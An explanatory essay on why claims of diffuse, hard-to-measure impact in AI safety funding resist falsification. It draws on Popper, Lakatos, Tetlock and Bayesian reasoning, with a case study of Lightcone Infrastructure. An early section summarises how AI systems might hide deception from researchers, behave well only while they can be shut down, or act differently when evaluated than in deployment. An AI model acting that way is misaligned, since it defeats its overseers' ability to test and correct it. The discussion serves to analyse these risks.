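# Unfalsifiable claims of diffuse impact in AI safety work

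## How AI safety work is judged, and what counts as diffuse impact

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and advocacy that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. One central worry is that very capable systems will develop aims their makers never intended, and act on them. People in the field write technical papers, draft legislation, run fellowships for newcomers and make videos for the public. Donors pay for much of this work, and their giving has grown quickly. *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), a guide from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts donations at around $9 million in 2017. In 2025 a single foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, and the main funder of 80,000 Hours), gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026.

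Donors have to decide which AI safety projects to fund. Supporters of many projects say the work matters through effects that are hard to count, such as changing what researchers regard as acceptable, drawing able people into the field, or shifting what the public argues about. Such effects can be real and important. But a project that achieves nothing can be described the same way, and a donor reading grant reports from one project of each kind may be unable to tell them apart.

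### Why success is hard to see

A charity that hands out malaria nets can count cases of malaria. AI safety work aims to prevent harm that is rare or has not happened yet, so there is usually nothing comparable to count. If no AI catastrophe has occurred by 2040, the work may have prevented one, the danger may always have been smaller than people feared, or the world may have been lucky. Observers could not tell which of these was true. If a catastrophe does occur, the lesson will come too late to guide grants.

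An earlier statement of the difficulty comes from Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, wished that AI safety research worked like car safety research. A manufacturer crashes a test car, the result gives a fairly good idea of what a real crash would do, and the worst case tends to be a handful of accidents followed by a recall. Karnofsky gave four reasons why tests of AI systems offer less comfort:

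- The Lance Armstrong problem takes its name from the cyclist who looked clean for years while running a sophisticated doping operation. If researchers change the training of a model and then catch it deceiving them less often, the model may have become more honest or merely better at hiding.
- The King Lear problem concerns power. Lear's daughters flattered him until he gave up the throne. An AI system might likewise behave well while humans can still shut it down and badly once they cannot, and nobody can safely run that test.
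- The lab mice problem was that the systems of 2022 could not yet do the things researchers most wanted to study, such as manipulating a supervisor, so researchers worked on weaker stand-ins.
- The first contact problem is that methods which work on AI of roughly human ability may fail on systems far beyond it.

Karnofsky expected the lab mice problem to be temporary, but the first problem on the list has become an everyday concern for regulators. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may behave very differently in deployment than in evaluations, because AI systems and the companies that build them learn what evaluators look for.

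Even a perfect test of a model's safety would not show whether a particular paper, fellowship or video had made the model any safer. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), a forum essay that Luc Brinkman co-wrote, uses the term "hidden failure" for a project that has no positive effect without the people running it realising. The essay treats impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness. Adoption means that people use, cite or fund the work, which a team can check fairly easily. Effectiveness means that the work, once adopted, reduces the danger. A project can be ineffective because it addresses the wrong problem, because its solution would not work even if a competent team carried it out, or because the team carries it out badly. One of the essay's examples is interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model, that is technically novel but does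 not help.

Because adoption and effectiveness multiply, a project can have users, citations and funding and still achieve nothing if its effectiveness is zero. If the work does harm, wider adoption makes the harm larger. In a podcast interview that the essay quotes, Karnofsky puts the odds that ambitious AI safety work does good at barely better than even. The essay does not identify any actual project that failed in this hidden way, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how often they do.

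### What funders go by

According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers mostly rely on personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar past grants. They reserve rough calculations for narrower questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or whether a bill will get through Congress. Ajeya Cotra, who took over Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants in late 2023, told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that most decisions between 2015 and 2022 had relied on heuristics like "this person is a cool researcher and cares about AI safety". Cotra thought this reasonable but unsatisfying, and wanted an account of why each line of research addressed a critical problem and what success would mean. But she acknowledged that working out such an account takes a great deal of effort and leaves money unspent in the meantime, and that the funder is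 still uncertain at the end and still wants to diversify its grants.

When donors or outside critics want firmer evidence, they turn to measurable proxies for impact, usually papers, citations, views and placements (the jobs that people take after a training programme). These proxies provide some useful information. A citation, for example, shows that another researcher found the paper worth mentioning. But they only record what happened, so they don't show a funder what difference the work made.

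The counterfactual impact of a piece of work is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a fellowship trains 20 people and 12 of them take jobs in AI safety, but 9 of the 20 would have taken such jobs anyway, its counterfactual impact is 3 people. A smaller fellowship that places 6 people, only 1 of whom would have found such a job without it, has a larger impact of 5 people, even though the first fellowship can advertise twice as many placements.

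Nobody can observe the 9 the way anyone can count the 12, and people in AI safety have made little effort even to estimate it. In January 2024, Chris Clay, who had assembled profiles of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, publicly asked for someone to work out what proportion would have entered the field without their fellowship. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), an audit of such programmes, found no sign that anyone had done so.

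### Metric bias

Metric bias means favouring work whose results are easy to count over work whose results matter more but are hard to count. It can occur without bad faith. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) set out to bring to the field the kind of open cost-effectiveness analysis that the charity evaluator GiveWell brought to global health. They measure quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, multiplying a video's views by its length and the share of it that people watch, then adjusting for the quality of the audience, how well the message comes across and how far Abramovitch and Chen agree with it. They started with YouTube videos because metrics were easiest to gather there, and they say the results should not cause large shifts in funding. This is a sensible way to begin, but until policy work is also scored, a donor who insists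 on scores will fund videos instead.

The scores can also rank the videos themselves in the wrong order. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), a reply whose author makes such videos and had disputed the ranking of their own channels, compares two videos. In May 2025, a little-known YouTube channel, Siliconversations, published a video devoted entirely to persuading viewers to email their political representatives about AI risk, using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. It drew at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. A polished collaboration between ControlAI and the animation channel Rational Animations drew 1.4 million views but led to far fewer emails.

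If emails were the goal, a funder who ranked the two by views would therefore have got the order wrong. The evidence is a bit uneven, since the figure for the larger video is based on conversations with the people involved and the reply gives no number. Emails are also only a proxy for impact, since two thousand messages may not change a single vote. The larger video may have started some viewers on a career change that takes years, a possibility the reply raises.

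Nobody in this case had tried to inflate anything, but people have a reason to try once money depends on a number. Goodhart's law and Campbell's law describe what follows. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Gasser and colleagues put it more plainly: people who know how others assess them begin to work for the metric and lose sight of the objective behind it. The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote about social programmes. His law says that the more decision-makers use a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. In a school experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains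 taught the pupils the answers to specific test items. Afterwards the scores no longer measured learning (Goodhart's point), and the teaching had also become worse (Campbell's).

The fellowship example shows how this could happen in AI safety. If a funder pays for placements, the easiest way for a fellowship to raise its count is to admit people who already have good prospects. Placements rise from 12 to 15, but the number that would have happened without the fellowship rises from 9 to 14, so the counterfactual impact falls from 3 to 1.

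Replacing a bad proxy with a better one helps, up to a point. The commenter tlevin had recommended donations to the Horizon Institute, which places technology fellows in the US government. In a 2025 comment on *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, tlevin argued that fellows' public outputs are a poor guide to what a talent programme achieves, and that where participants end up shortly afterwards is a better one. That seems right, but it brings the funder back to counting placements.

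### Diffuse impact

Even a well-chosen count would miss some effects. Diffuse impact is an effect spread over many people and long causal chains, with no single output that shows it. It usually occurs through changes in norms, talent or public debate.

The first example is a hypothetical change in norms. A small institute spends two years urging AI companies to publish the safety tests that their models fail. Five years later, most companies do so, but each gives its own reasons and none mentions the institute.

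One example involving talent would be a student who drops out of a university reading group on AI risk after a month but passes the reading list to a flatmate. The flatmate eventually runs a government team that tests AI models, and hires thirty people for it. The reading group would have no record of this and would count the student only as a dropout.

In public debate, an essay might coin a phrase for a danger and be read by a few hundred people. A journalist picks up the phrase second-hand, and three years later a legislator who has never heard of the essay uses the phrase to explain a vote.

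Real advocates describe their work in much the same terms. Cotra argues that an idea such as a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development takes years of discussion before decision-makers consider it an option. The 80,000 Hours guide says that when governments set up AI safety institutes, they needed hundreds of people with technical governance experience, and many of those they found had gained it in grant-supported fellowships and research programmes. Both claims are plausible. But the guide does not estimate how many of these people would have gained the experience some other way, so its claim has the same gap as the earlier count of 12 placements had before the 9 were taken into account.

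A single project often has both direct and diffuse effects. The 2,000 emails were a direct result that somebody could count, while any change in how the viewers later talked about AI with their friends would be diffuse.

The difficulty of measuring an effect gives a funder no reason to assume either that the effect is small or that it exists. Suppose a policy briefing raises the chance that a legislature passes an important safety law from 30 to 35 per cent. That large effect could be worth more than everything else its authors ever do, but it is hard to measure because the legislature votes once, and neither a win nor a defeat reveals whether the chance beforehand was 30 or 35 per cent. A reminder email that brings three extra people to a seminar has a small effect, which an organiser can easily measure by sending the email to a random half of the mailing list. If nobody in the legislature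 had read the briefing, the chance would have stayed at 30 per cent, yet the public record of the vote could look exactly the same.

Metrics miss some value, but their critics sometimes overcorrect by concluding that diffuse work need not show any evidence of value. This follows only if countable results are the only possible evidence, and everyday grantmaking shows that they are not. Grantmakers who rarely calculate still question people who worked with an applicant, consult neutral experts and look at how similar projects turned out. There are more careful arguments for sparing diffuse work from measurement, and they should be considered separately. But a donor who accepts the inference as it stands can no longer tell diffuse success from hidden failure, especially when no observation could count against the claim of influence.

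Four safeguards make it possible to ask for evidence without relying on whatever is easiest to count. The people behind a project can write down their theory of change, which sets out the steps by which the work is supposed to reach its goal and the assumption behind each step. They can make predictions in advance and keep a dated record of which outcomes will count and how they will judge them. Evaluators can estimate what would have happened without the work by finding a comparison group of similar people or cases that it did not reach. Funders can commission expert review, in which qualified people who did not produce the work judge its quality or influence.

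## When a claim of influence cannot be shown wrong

The four safeguards only help with claims that could be shown false. A claim is falsifiable if it names, or clearly implies, a possible observation that would count against it. A claim of influence is unfalsifiable if there is no such observation, or if its defenders would explain away any that turned up. People often use "unfalsifiable" more loosely, for any claim that nobody has checked, which treats very different situations as the same.

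Suppose a weekly newsletter on AI policy goes out to legislators and their staff, and its editor applies for a grant. The editor's claims might be:

- Not yet measured: "At least half of the technology committee's staff read us." Nobody has asked them, but an afternoon of phone calls could prove the editor wrong.
- Too costly to measure: "Reading us raises a legislator's chance of supporting mandatory safety tests by two percentage points." An experimenter could send the newsletter to a random half of a group of legislators and compare their votes. But a reliable test of so small an effect needs nearly 20,000 legislators, and the fifty US state legislatures have about 7,400 between them.
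- Too vague to test: "We have helped to shape the conversation about AI." Whatever people go on to say about AI, the editor can call it the shaped conversation.
- Protected by immunising moves: "We have persuaded the committee's chair to back safety tests." The chair then votes against them, and the editor replies that the chair privately agrees but cannot say so. An immunising move is a change to a claim whose only effect is to save it from contrary evidence.

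The claim about two percentage points is falsifiable because it is definite enough to be wrong, even if a funder has to settle for weaker evidence than an experiment would give. The claim about shaping the conversation is unfalsifiable as it stands, but the editor could fix it by saying who now talks differently, and how. The claim about the chair was fully testable at first, but the editor's defence of it made it untestable.

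### Claims that fit everything

The philosopher Karl Popper wanted to know what separated Einstein's physics from theories that seemed able to explain anything. Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler about a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper suspected that Adler had interpreted the earlier cases in the same way.

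Under Adler's theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it might do so because he feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime. A man who dies trying to save the child might equally feel inferior and need to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. Because the theory can explain both men so easily, neither case supports it.

Einstein's theory, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place, which astronomers could check only during an eclipse. Until Arthur Eddington's expedition did so in 1919, the prediction was, like the claim about the committee's staff, untested but open to refutation. Popper complained that astrologers made their prophecies so vague that they could hardly fail. He said that Marx's followers had started with testable predictions about the coming revolution but, when these failed, reinterpreted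 both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

Popper thought an untestable theory could still be true, and he had no doubt that Freud and Adler had seen some important things correctly. Similarly, a newsletter that claims to have shaped the conversation may have done so, but the claim gives the donor no way to check. Popper also held that testability comes in degrees, and that a theory is better the more it rules out. "At least half of the staff read us" rules out more than "some of the staff read us", so the donor learns more if phone calls to the staff don't refute it.

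### Honest repairs and empty ones

Popper knew that determined people can save any theory from refutation. *Falsifiability*, a chapter of his *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, lists four ways to do it: add a hypothesis invented for the purpose, change a definition, doubt the experimenter, or doubt the theorist's competence. He still allowed added hypotheses, but only if they made the theory more testable.

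The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper had underestimated how stubborn good scientists are. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) pointed out that Newton's theory could not properly explain even the motion of the moon when Newton published it. Some Newtonians, like some Marxists, would have been unable to say what experiment would make them give up their theory. So the founder of an AI safety project who cannot immediately say what would prove it useless is not necessarily being evasive.

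Defending a theory that seems to have been refuted can also be worthwhile. Lakatos, in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, discusses William Prout's theory that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine at 35.5, which seemed to refute it. A defender could reply that the samples were not pure, although they had passed every known purification test. This reply rescued the theory, but it also gave chemists a reason to look for a new way of separating chlorine. The defence eventually succeeded, because ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37.

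Lakatos called a research programme progressive when its changes lead to new facts, and degenerating when its defenders only invent explanations for facts they already know. Marxists had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrial society. They explained why it came in industrially backward Russia only after it had happened.

The editor could repair the claim about the chair by saying that the chair privately agrees but cannot say so, which nobody could check. The editor could instead say that the chair argued for safety tests at a party meeting on 3 March and lost. Other people at the meeting could deny this, so the repaired claim could be shown wrong in a new way.

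Lakatos wanted critics to be lenient with young research programmes, which may need decades to produce results. He did not think it dishonest to keep trying to revive a degenerating one, as long as its defenders kept the record public. That seems right for work on norms, which can take just as long. But a physicist who clings to a failing theory mainly risks a career, while extending a project for another ten years also spends money that donors could give to someone else. Donors therefore need to see the failed predictions as well as the new explanation.

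### How people explain evidence away

A chapter of Maarten Boudry's *Here be Dragons* (2011), based on a paper with Johan Braeckman, discusses how beliefs are protected from contrary evidence. It distinguishes an immunising strategy, an argument that defenders bring in from outside, from an epistemic defence mechanism, which is part of the belief itself. Conspiracy theories have such a mechanism. Competent conspirators would hide their tracks, so believers treat missing evidence as a sign that the conspiracy worked.

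Claims of diffuse impact come with a similar explanation for missing evidence, because a funder should expect a diffuse effect to leave no obvious trace. That explanation may be true, as it was for the reading group that counted its most useful member as a dropout. But a project that influenced nobody would also leave no trace, so the lack of one cannot support the claim.

Boudry sorts the escapes into five types, with examples from astrology, parapsychology, psychoanalysis and elsewhere. It is easy to imagine each of them in a grant report:

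- Moving targets: defenders switch between a bold and a modest reading of the same words. "We changed how Congress thinks about AI" shrinks under questioning to "we took part in the debate", then grows back in the next appeal for money.
- Explaining after the event: a water diviner refused to count his failures, on the ground that his powers were not working at those moments. A fellowship does much the same if it counts as "our community" only those alumni who later did well.
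- Conspiracy thinking: "Officials never mention us because they cannot afford to be seen taking our advice."
- Changing the rules: some alternative therapists reject clinical trials because every patient is unique. An organiser could say that every conversation is unique, so nobody can compare people who came with people who stayed away.
- Invisible escape clauses: parapsychologists have blamed failed experiments on the presence of sceptics. The host of a private dialogue might say that it works only while nobody evaluates it.

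Some of these excuses will be true. Officials do hide whose advice they take, and an evaluator in the room can ruin a confidential meeting. A host who raised the problem when applying for the grant, and suggested another way to judge the dialogue, is much more believable than one who thought of it after a bad review. Boudry adds that people can make such excuses without much conscious planning.

Political experts have defended failed forecasts in similar ways. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' predictions over roughly two decades and asked them to account for the results. Many whose predictions had failed still trusted the theories behind those predictions, and Tetlock grouped their reasons into seven "belief system defences". The right-hand column gives an invented claim of diffuse impact for each defence.

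| Defence | The same defence for diffuse impact |
|---|---|
| The conditions for my forecast never arose | "Our training would have changed the ministry, but we only raised half the budget." |
| An outside shock intervened | "The norm was taking hold until the election brought in a new government." |
| It almost happened | "The bill lost by two votes, which shows how far we had moved the debate." |
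| I was wrong only on timing | "Attitudes are shifting more slowly than we said. Look again in ten years." |
| Politics is too unpredictable | "Nobody can foresee how ideas spread, so the missed target means nothing." |
| I made the right mistake | "We exaggerated the danger, but that was better than leaving people complacent." |
| Something improbable happened | "We had a 90 per cent chance of success and were unlucky." |

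Each of these defences could accurately explain what went wrong. The warning sign in Tetlock's experts was uneven use of them. Experts whose forecasts had failed often said they had almost been right, but those whose forecasts had come true seldom said they had almost been wrong. Funders can look for the same imbalance. An organisation that treats a two-vote defeat as a sign of growing influence should also admit after a two-vote victory that it nearly lost.

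### Why untestable beliefs appeal to people

The psychologists Justin Friesen, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested whether people gain something from beliefs that facts cannot disprove. *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability* (2014) reports their four experiments on religion and politics, which had 575 participants in total, according to Friesen's summary.

In the first experiment, participants read an invented article about a conference on science and God. The article concluded either that nobody would ever prove or disprove God's existence or that evidence would one day settle the question. Religious participants who read that the question would stay open reported stronger belief afterwards.

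In the second experiment, Americans judged President Obama's performance. Science on Religion's *When being unfalsifiable is a good thing* explains that everyone read about five criteria, and that half were also told they could find data on two of them. In that half, opponents criticised Obama less harshly and supporters praised him less strongly, though the change among supporters was smaller.

In the other two experiments, participants read facts they disliked. When religious participants read that the discovery of the Higgs boson undermined religion, they put more weight on untestable reasons for belief, such as the idea that a moral life needs God. Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage read about how children of same-sex parents fare. On both sides, people who read a result that went against their view were more likely to call the issue a matter of moral opinion rather than fact.

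These findings are modest evidence, though they fit a familiar temptation. The average experiment had about 144 participants, or 72 for each version of the text, and the comparisons depended on what people believed beforehand. No replication seems to have appeared. A related paper, *Divine intuition* (Shenhav, Rand and Greene, 2012), reported that thinking style influences belief in God, but a 2020 replication found that changing people's thinking style had no effect on their religious belief.

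The participants were also defending their faith or politics rather than a project they run. A summary in The Psychologist notes that untestable beliefs may have psychological value when they concern something like the wrongness of genocide. Whether a newsletter changed a policy is a question of fact, and its editor has no similar reason to keep the claim untestable. If the Obama result holds up, it is the most useful one for funders, because reminding people that data existed was enough to make them more moderate.

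### Weak evidence as a likelihood ratio

Most claims of influence come with some evidence, and a donor needs to know how strongly that evidence supports them. A likelihood ratio measures this as the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a donor thinks there is a 0.30 probability that the newsletter influenced a new AI policy. The editor then reports that several officials have praised the newsletter and that people in government talk about its themes more than they used to. The donor judges that the editor would have had such things to report with probability 0.90 if the newsletter had influenced the policy, and 0.85 if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

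(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.85) = 0.270 / 0.865 ≈ 0.31

The report sounds impressive and fits the claim very well, yet it moves the donor by one percentage point.

Now suppose someone finds an early draft of the policy containing a paragraph from the newsletter, including its typing error. Such a find is unlikely even if the newsletter influenced the policy, so its probability is, say, 0.20 in that case and 0.01 if the newsletter had no influence. The ratio is 20, which raises the donor's probability of influence from 0.30 to about 0.90. Process tracing is a method of searching for traces like this one.

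If the donor searches the drafts and finds nothing, the probability falls to about 0.26, because the probabilities after each possible search result, weighted by how likely that result is, must average to the 0.30 the donor started with. If one outcome raises the probability of influence, the other must lower it. This is Popper's complaint about Adler in exact form. An editor cannot treat the passing of a law as proof of influence and also treat its defeat as proof that the newsletter frightened the industry into lobbying. If a claim fits every possible observation equally well, the likelihood ratio is always 1, and no observation can move the donor from 0.30.

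Testimonials often have a ratio close to 1 because of how people collect them. Say the newsletter has 5,000 readers, and one in 500 would call any competent newsletter influential. The editor can then collect ten glowing quotations even if no reader ever made a different decision because of it. Ten independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 1.06 would raise the donor's probability from 0.30 to about 0.43, but these quotations are far from independent because one editor picked them from the friendliest readers. A testimonial is much stronger evidence if the donor chose the official at random and the official names a decision that would have gone the other way.

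"People talk about this more now" is also weak evidence of influence, because public discussion of AI risk grew greatly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The topics covered by an AI risk newsletter that started that autumn would have spread even if nobody had read the newsletter.

### The case of Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit in Berkeley, is a harder case than an invented newsletter. It runs LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk; the more specialised AI Alignment Forum; and a conference campus called Lighthaven. Much of what it hopes to achieve is diffuse. It depends on donors and asked them for about $2 million to keep going through 2026.

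Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, claimed in an earlier application on the funding site Manifund that the team's work on the two forums had "majorly influenced" the strategy of "basically everyone" then working on existential risk from AI (the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future). The later appeal says that Lightcone has played a substantial role in how the world is grappling with smarter-than-human AI, "probably for the better".

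A survey could refute Habryka's claim about "basically everyone". A researcher could draw 100 names at random from the staff lists of organisations in the field and, before mentioning LessWrong, ask each person what had shaped their strategy. A follow-up question could ask what they would have worked on without it. If "basically everyone" means 95 per cent, the number reporting a major influence would very rarely fall below 88, so a result of 60 would show that Habryka was wrong.

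The researcher would first have to establish where people got their ideas and when their views changed. Someone who picked up a LessWrong idea from a colleague may not know where it came from. The forum dates from 2009, but Habryka's team relaunched it in 2017, so the team can't take credit for a change in someone's views in 2011.

Lightcone does offer evidence, and some of it is good. Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that one LessWrong post was a major factor in his coming to work on the research plans it explained. Hubinger was describing a particular decision of his own, so this is strong evidence about one person. It is much weaker evidence about the whole field, because Habryka chose which quotations to include. When Lina Khan headed the US Federal Trade Commission, she answered a question about her "p(doom)", her estimated probability of an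 AI catastrophe. Habryka traces this unusual term to LessWrong comments. If that is right, language from the forum reached a senior official's interviewer, but this does not show that it affected any decision.

The British entrepreneur and government adviser Matt Clifford described visiting the Beijing Academy of AI before an international summit and being struck by how closely its list of AI risks resembled one from a LessWrong post. That resemblance is more likely if LessWrong's ideas had reached Beijing. It is also fairly likely if both had drawn on the same research papers, or if the ideas had arrived through unofficial talks between experts, which Clifford also mentions. Clifford admitted to not knowing how much of the resemblance was causal, and Lightcone fairly included that admission when quoting Clifford.

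Lightcone also cites its reach. *AI 2027*, a scenario of how powerful AI might arrive, drew more than 9 million views on a website Lightcone built, and the US vice president read it. Almost twice as many people visited LessWrong in 2025 as in earlier years. Lightcone says these numbers mean nothing unless the material reaches people with influence and improves their decisions.

It lists subjects that LessWrong took up early, including deep learning, COVID and prediction markets, as a sign of good judgement. Popper's warning that confirmations are easy to find applies here. Assessing the forum's judgement would also require a list of the subjects it took up early that came to nothing.

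The claim that this influence was "probably for the better" is far harder to check. Lightcone says that ideas from LessWrong have heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, but these companies are building the systems that worry Lightcone. The ideas may have made the leaders more careful, or may have convinced them that powerful AI was close and worth racing to build. Evidence that the leaders read LessWrong is about equally likely in both cases, so it is almost no help in judging whether the influence was good.

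Lightcone acknowledges that it is "exceptionally hard" to know whether one is improving humanity's long-run future. It agrees with critics that the timelines in *AI 2027* are too short, and says it is not obvious that the attention did good. In the Manifund application, Habryka volunteers that some graduates of a training camp the team co-founded went on to make AI more capable at major companies. People trying to protect a claim from evidence do not usually supply evidence against it. The claim "for the better" is vague and would take a lot of resources to check, but Lightcone has not shielded it from counterevidence.

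Some of the appeal's claims are easier to test than others. Lightcone gives itself around 30 per cent of the credit for *AI 2027*, and it is hard to think of an observation that would show the right figure was 10 per cent. Its claim about *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the Democratic Party, is more specific. Lightcone built the report's website within a week, and says that without it the link would probably have led to an embedded PDF. An experimenter could have sent half of the visitors to a PDF and counted how many in each group read to the end. This could have shown that the website made no difference to readers, though it would not have measured the report's effect on the party.

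So the same organisation, doing much the same kind of work, has made some claims that a survey or an experiment could refute and others that hardly anything could. Work whose results are easy to count can also lead to claims that are hard to refute. A charity that gives out malaria nets might say that it has "built a culture of health", and then explain a rise in malaria cases as a sign that more people now see a doctor. Popper argued in *Falsifiability* that one cannot tell from a theory's logical form whether it is open to refutation, because that depends on the methods people apply to it. Whether a claim can be tested depends on how people state and defend it, even when the work is diffuse. Lightcone could replace "for the better" with a claim about one decision at one AI company, and say beforehand what the people who made that decision would have to report for the claim to be wrong.

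## The argument for sparing diffuse work from measurement

Some people think that asking diffuse work for evidence does more harm than good. Not all of them are making excuses, and their reasons fit together into an argument with five steps:

1. Much of the most valuable influence is diffuse.
2. Nobody can measure it in time to help with decisions.
3. Judging work by what people can measure pushes them towards worse work.
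4. So missing results are not evidence that a project has failed.
5. So the project deserves credit or funding without further tests.

G Gordon Worley III makes nearly the whole argument in *Illegible impact is still impact* (2020), a forum post written for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. Worley calls an effect legible if people can easily measure it and have a model that links it to good outcomes. Filling a seat at a talk, so that the speaker feels encouraged to continue, has an illegible effect. So does helping a depressed friend who later finds a better job and donates more.

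Worley worries that people who work hard but see no sign of achieving anything will lose heart and then achieve less than they could have. Worley's remedy begins with accepting that illegible impact still counts. The post praises a hotel where effective altruists could work without pressure to produce legible results. But Worley admits that praise for illegible impact can lead to "throwing money after ineffective charities". Worley trusts the community to be clever enough to avoid this, and offers no way to tell whether a particular charity is ineffective.

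Other writers have defended the separate premises more fully, and usually without drawing Worley's conclusion.

### Problems that leaders do not understand

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, gives a reason to think that the most valuable work is hard to see. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a legible problem looks unsolved, but they will not hold it back over an illegible one, which is obscure or falls into a common blind spot. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to delay release and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

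Suppose leaders will release a powerful AI as soon as researchers have solved every legible problem, which will take five years. One illegible problem will take eight. The AI then comes out three years too early. If more researchers join the work on legible problems and finish it in four years, the AI comes out four years too early. But if someone gets the leaders to understand the eight-year problem, they wait until researchers have solved that too. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

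Making a problem legible is a diffuse effect. Years of essays, talks and conversations lead many people to worry about something they used to ignore. If Dai is right, a funder who counts only solved problems will overlook some of the best work in the field and may pay for work that does harm. Dai's legible problems are different from Worley's legible results, though, since a philosopher could publish ten well-cited papers on a problem that no minister has heard of.

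Several commenters on Dai's post doubted that leaders would hold back even for problems they understood. One pointed out that xAI won a $200 million Pentagon contract about a week after its chatbot, Grok, had started identifying as Hitler. Dai replied to a similar objection that the argument still works for whichever problems are likely to delay a release. This is a fair reply, because anyone can look at which problems have delayed releases so far. But it also makes the argument less important, because if hardly any problem delays a release, solving most problems does not bring the release forward.

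Dai had already considered a reply from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that work on today's models can build the knowledge needed for harder problems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, deals with a legible problem, but researchers may need to learn to align current models before they can align much stronger ones. Another commenter argued that safety work is most productive once a problem is legible, because researchers can then run experiments on it.

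The same commenter discussed Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose move to Anthropic had prompted Dai's post. Carlsmith was to work on the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave. The commenter thought that without Carlsmith, the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

The researcher John Wentworth shares Dai's preference for illegible problems, but for a different reason. He thinks people who make progress on legible problems often make the illegible ones worse, and gives RLHF as the main example. He is suspicious of Dai's reasoning because it is an argument against doing something good on the grounds that others will react badly.

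None of these replies establishes how much of the most valuable work is diffuse, but the discussion exposed a difficulty for funders. Nearly any applicant can claim to be working on something illegible, because researchers who study today's models may believe that their own problems are the ones executives fail to grasp. One commenter asked how to distinguish people who were making worthwhile things understandable from people who were wasting their time. Another suspected that legibility correlates with importance, and asked for an example of a problem that had once looked obscure and now looked obviously important.

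Dai responded with a second post, *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), listing the safety problems Dai had tried to explain to others over the years. Dai says that some have become more legible, perhaps partly because of these efforts, and that others remain illegible to many important groups. This is a good way to report diffuse work, because Dai includes the failures and does not assume that these efforts caused every success.

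Funders can also check for the effect Dai's theory predicts, because leaders can describe a problem once it has become legible to them. An interviewer could ask thirty managers at AI companies which unsolved problems would make them delay a release, and ask again two years later. Funders have a reason to keep checking, since Dai argues that direct work on a problem can change from helpful to harmful once the problem becomes legible, if other illegible problems remain. So a funder who accepts Dai's case for the first step needs more information about what leaders think.

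### Why advocacy is hard to measure

The best defence of the second and third steps is an article about political advocacy in general, by Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011) compares two American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform worked for decades and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, media work, coalitions and grassroots organising, and Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010. Supporters of a limit on carbon emissions ran a similar campaign for more than a decade, with the backing of large businesses and a former vice president who made an Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor.

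Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck". If so, an evaluator who judged the campaigns by their results would have praised one and criticised the other for something neither controlled. They say the chains of cause and effect in politics are so foggy that it is almost impossible to evaluate a single project.

Evaluators cannot easily judge progress along the way either. A cause can stay off the political agenda for decades and then move within months. Meeting an interim goal may be a misleading sign of progress, because a victory in one state can be a fluke, and a modest reform can exhaust the campaigners or alarm their opponents. A defeat can be misleading too. The campaign for the Equal Rights Amendment failed to change the US constitution, but it led the courts to make many of the changes its supporters wanted. For these reasons Teles and Schmitt regard an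 advocate's plans as "at best loose guides".

Twelve years later they discussed the article with the consultancy Firetail in *A shield not a sword* (2023). Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. The advocate spins once a day and almost always gets an empty chamber, but one with no bullet ready will miss the opportunity when it comes.

If we take the numbers literally, a three-year grant covers about 1,095 spins, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

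1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^1,095 ≈ 0.05

A funder who insisted on a victory within three years would therefore reject about 95 of every 100 perfectly prepared advocates. People who expect very powerful AI within a few years add that there is no time for a longer evaluation.

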